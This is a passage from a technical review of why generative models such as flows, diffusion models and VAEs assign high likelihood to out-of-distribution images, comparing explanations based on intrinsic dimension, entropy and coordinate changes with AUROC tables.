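Kamkari and colleagues turned the idea into a detector that accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. They estimate the dimension from the trained model, using a flow's derivatives or a diffusion model's scores, and calibrate the estimate on the training data. The table gives AUROCs with and without the dimension requirement, along with results for the normalized autoencoder. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

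| Training data | Anomalies | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 | 0.995 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
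| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.965 |

The improvement on house numbers is far too large to be due to chance, but the scores somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice. A detector with two thresholds has no single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues try every pair of thresholds and take the best detection rate at each false-alarm rate. A real user would not know which pair is best for future anomalies. Setting the dimension threshold to zero also reduces the detector to a likelihood test, so by this measure it can never do worse than likelihood alone.

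The results support the geometric explanation but do not fully isolate it. Local dimension correlates with visual complexity, and a correction based on compressed PNG file size raised the same flow's score on house numbers from 0.063 to 0.835. However, that correction lowered the score from 0.987 to 0.771 for a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

Another limitation is that, for a flow, the method must compute the full matrix of derivatives for each image. Bomatter and colleagues consider this computation prohibitive for modern flow-matching models.

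### Local correlations and low entropy

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2020 that the architecture causes the failure. In Kamkari and colleagues' summary of the argument, convolutional flows mostly learn high-frequency detail and how neighbouring pixels depend on each other. Images of house numbers are smooth, so their pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, and a flow that has learned to predict pixels this way gives them a high density. This would explain the effects of blur and noise. However, the failure cannot depend on one type of layer, because PixelCNN, VAEs and diffusion models fail too. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that these models have a similar bias.

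Another explanation concerns entropy, H(P) = −E[log p(x)], which is low when a distribution is concentrated. Kim and Yoon build on an identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For normal data P, anomalies Q and a model p_θ,

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

The left side should be positive for a useful detector. Even if the model fits P perfectly, which makes the second divergence zero, the anomalies have a higher average log-density than the normal data whenever their entropy is lower by more than KL(Q ‖ p_θ).

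Suppose that every pixel of the normal images is an independent standard Gaussian, that the model is exact, and that the anomalies are the same kind of image with a tenth of the contrast. Per pixel, the anomalies have 2.30 nats less entropy than the normal images, and their KL divergence from the normal images is 1.81 nats, so their log-density is 0.50 nats higher on average than that of the normal images. Over 3,072 pixels, the difference is about 1,520 nats.

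Here the model has no error, and in practice its samples would never include one of these faint images. The most probable single image is a uniform grey, but almost every sample is far from it because there is much more volume further out.

A typicality test flags inputs whose log-density is unusually high or unusually low, so it would easily catch the faint images. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790, but its AUROC against CelebA was only 0.421. The test gave its highest anomaly scores to ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds, because CIFAR-10 itself covers a very wide range of likelihoods.

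Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers only. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from a very low value to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or less than three grey levels, which a person would barely notice. The experiment shows how little the likelihood depends on an image's content. It does not show that entropy is the cause, because the noise also moves the images off any thin surface where the density is high and makes them less smooth, and convolutional flows assign higher likelihood to smooth images.

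### A change of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a point's density depends on the coordinates that describe the data, but whether it is an anomaly should not. If events occur at random, one second apart on average, the density of a gap of x seconds is e^(−x). This is 0.99 for a gap of 0.01 seconds and 0.05 for a gap of 3 seconds, so a detector that flags low densities ranks the long gap as more anomalous. If the instrument records the logarithm of the gap instead, the density becomes x · e^(−x), which is 0.0099 for the short gap and 0.15 for the long one. The detector now ranks the short gap as more anomalous, although the events are the same and both densities are exact.

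Le Lan and Dinh proved that a change of coordinates can produce any ranking at all. Choose a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate of x as it is except the last, and replace that one with

∫ p(x_<D, t) / s(x_<D, t) dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to x_D and x_<D stands for the other coordinates. The new coordinate stretches the space around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x). Dividing the old density p(x) by this factor leaves exactly s(x). Changing one pixel value out of thousands is therefore enough, and a suitable s also defeats the typicality test.

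Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not help. In two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. For example, if the data follow a standard Gaussian, one can swap an outlier with an ordinary point and the data will still follow that distribution.

Pixel values themselves depend on many such choices, including the response of the camera's sensor and the way software shrinks the image. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) shows the same problem in particle physics. After one change of variables, a search for low-density events fails to find the signal.

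The argument shows that density detectors have no general guarantee. It does not explain why so many models fail on house numbers, since those models all use ordinary pixel values. It also requires anomalies to have positive density under the true distribution, because no smooth change of coordinates can make a zero density positive.

One remedy is to divide the density by that of a background distribution, which describes what anomalies might look like. A change of coordinates rescales both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. Duarte and colleagues give the classical justification, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the likelihood ratio is the best possible test between two known distributions. However, someone has to guess the background distribution.

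A plain density score amounts to the same ratio with a uniform background. It is the right test if anomalies are equally likely to be any possible image, and nearly all possible images look like static. This fits the results of Bomatter and colleagues, whose flow detected added noise perfectly but failed on blur.

### Whether the models are wrong

In 2021, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blamed model error for the high densities at house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh describe them as assuming that the distributions of photographs and house numbers have disjoint supports. The true density of CIFAR-10 would then be zero at every house number, so a model with a high density there would be wrong. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap.

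That reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose an image of a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least 30 grey levels in a typical pixel, and the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level. The density that each photograph contributes at the house number is then about 1.4 million nats below its peak. This is still positive, but an exact model would easily flag the image. So the density these models have learned for house numbers is probably wrong. Blurred or faint photographs are much closer to real ones, so even their true density may be too high to flag them.

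Kamkari and colleagues also think that the supports are disjoint, but they reject the idea that the models fit badly. In their tests, likelihood also failed to separate a model's own samples from OOD images. A model's density is exactly right for its own samples, so poor fit cannot explain this failure. Improving the model may not help detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found no strong link between how good a generative model is and how well it detects OOD images. In one of its examples, detection improved steadily as the model's covariance became less accurate.

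Most of these explanations are compatible. The geometric one explains how a model can assign high density to a region it never samples from, and the bias towards local correlations suggests why that region contains images of house numbers. Low dimension and low entropy largely coincide. In the three-dimensional mixture, for example, the OOD component's extra thin direction lowers its entropy by log 10⁸, or 18.4 nats. Model error is also compatible with the other explanations, because the error can be very large in density but negligible in probability.

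Researchers still disagree about whether a perfectly estimated density would have found the anomalies, and the answer probably differs between images of house numbers and blurred photographs. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) still describe the ultimate cause of the failure as unresolved.

### Testing all the latent coordinates

Another kind of test is possible when the latent space has as many dimensions as the data. A well-trained flow turns normal images into standard Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 latent values of one CIFAR-10 image should look like independent draws from a bell curve. Bomatter and colleagues check this with two statistics, one for the distribution of the values and one for regular patterns among them. They don't use the flow's Jacobian determinant or the likelihood.

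This raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.179 to 0.986 on CelebA against SVHN. The AUROC reached only 0.671 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The latent vectors of some SVHN house numbers contained visible checkerboard patterns. Large plain backgrounds also left traces in the latent vectors, so the method wrongly flags some normal photographs.

A full-dimensional model has a practical advantage here, because such a test would have very little data with only 20 latent values. However, the test isn't guaranteed to work on individual images. In theory, normal images as a group become Gaussian noise, but the swap described by Le Lan and Dinh shows that a single anomaly could also become ordinary noise.

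### Densities on compressed codes

A two-step model avoids the imbalance between the many directions off the surface and the few along it, but a density on its codes still misses anomalies such as (0, 0, 1). As in the three-variable example, the remedy is to add the reconstruction error. If the data are a smooth surface plus a little Gaussian noise of variance γ, the full log-density near the surface is approximately

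log p_Z(f(x)) − ½ log det(J_gᵀ J_g) − ‖x − g(f(x))‖² / (2γ) − ½(D − d) log(2πγ).

The first two terms give the density along the surface, the third is a weighted reconstruction error, and the last is the same for every input. An M-flow learns a surface first and then a density on it, which gives all the parts except γ. A probabilistic autoencoder fits a flow to an autoencoder's codes, which gives the code density and the reconstruction error. The designer has to choose γ in both cases.

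In *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind from a VAE whose prior is a flow. They added a reconstruction score because autoencoders sometimes map OOD inputs to codes with high density. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects, the detector did not perform as well as the best flow-based detectors.

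Compression does not remove the problem of thin surfaces either. In the mixture of Kamkari and colleagues, both components are thin in the third direction. If an encoder drops that direction and keeps the other two, the relative peak density is 1 for the normal component and 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸ = 100 for the OOD component, the same ratio as before. The OOD component has the higher peak because of a direction in which normal data vary and the anomalies do not, and a good encoder has to keep that direction.

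Compression also leaves the choice of coordinates open. An autoencoder can change which codes have higher density by stretching some regions of the latent space and shrinking others, and detectors that use only log p_Z omit the determinant term that corrects for this. Le Lan and Dinh point out that their argument holds even for a short code that contains only relevant information.

In an ordinary VAE, the mismatch between the codes and the standard Gaussian prior also hurts detection. When Li and colleagues plotted the codes of a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the codes of MNIST digits were well separated from those of the clothing but not from samples of the prior. They therefore fit a new distribution to the codes after training, as a two-step model does, and correct for the complexity of each image.

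### Varying d, and flows on pretrained features

*BUSSARD* (Schween, Kruse and Rosenhahn, 2026) varies the latent dimension directly. Its system looks for odd relationships between objects in photographs of rooms, such as a plate on a chair. It describes each relationship with three words and turns each word into 300 numbers with a pretrained language model, which gives D = 900. An autoencoder compresses the 900 numbers to d numbers, and a flow fitted to these codes gives the anomaly score.

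Detection was best at d = 512. Both smaller codes and codes nearly as large as the input did worse. For photographs of dining rooms, the AUROC was 0.979 with d = 512 and 0.854 when the flow was applied to all 900 numbers without an autoencoder. The flow without an autoencoder did worse than a simple method that counts how often each relationship occurs, which scored 0.905.

This is good evidence that compression can help a flow, but we can infer little about the intrinsic dimension of the data from the value 512. The dining-room photographs contain only about 80 different relationships, and 80 points always fit in a flat subspace of 79 dimensions. The best d probably depends more on how the two networks train. The way the system combined the three words also mattered. When Schween and colleagues multiplied the three lists of numbers together instead of joining them end to end, a code of only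 128 numbers reached an AUROC of 0.965. They judged each d by its AUROC, which requires labelled anomalies.

Many industrial detectors instead fit a flow to the features of a pretrained image network. The flow keeps every dimension of the features, but the network has already discarded much of the pixel detail that makes flow scores misleading on raw images. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested three such detectors on MVTec AD and on VisA, a similar dataset. They also replaced each flow with one whose determinant is the same for every input, so that the score depends only on the latent vector's distance from the centre. The table gives the average AUROC for whole images and its standard deviation over three runs.

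| Detector | MVTec AD, usual flow | MVTec AD, constant determinant | VisA, usual flow | VisA, constant determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 0.913 ± 0.015 | 0.910 ± 0.009 | 0.880 ± 0.017 | 0.877 ± 0.006 |
| U-Flow | 0.927 ± 0.046 | 0.945 ± 0.006 | 0.846 ± 0.067 | 0.856 ± 0.006 |
| CFlow | 0.725 ± 0.128 | 0.908 ± 0.011 | 0.825 ± 0.083 | 0.884 ± 0.009 |

A constant determinant did not fix the pixel-based flows of Nalisnick and colleagues, but in flows on features it made the results much more stable and greatly improved the weakest detector. The comparison does not measure how much the features themselves contribute, because it includes no flow on pixels.

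Kim and Yoon's results suggest that a pretrained classifier's features can account for nearly all of a detector's accuracy. They added noise to each test image before computing its likelihood under a flow, with more noise for images that the classifier scored as less similar to the training data. This gave an AUROC of at least 0.92 on all ten pairs of datasets. But the classifier's similarity score, without any flow, did at least as well on nine of the ten. The method also worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise.
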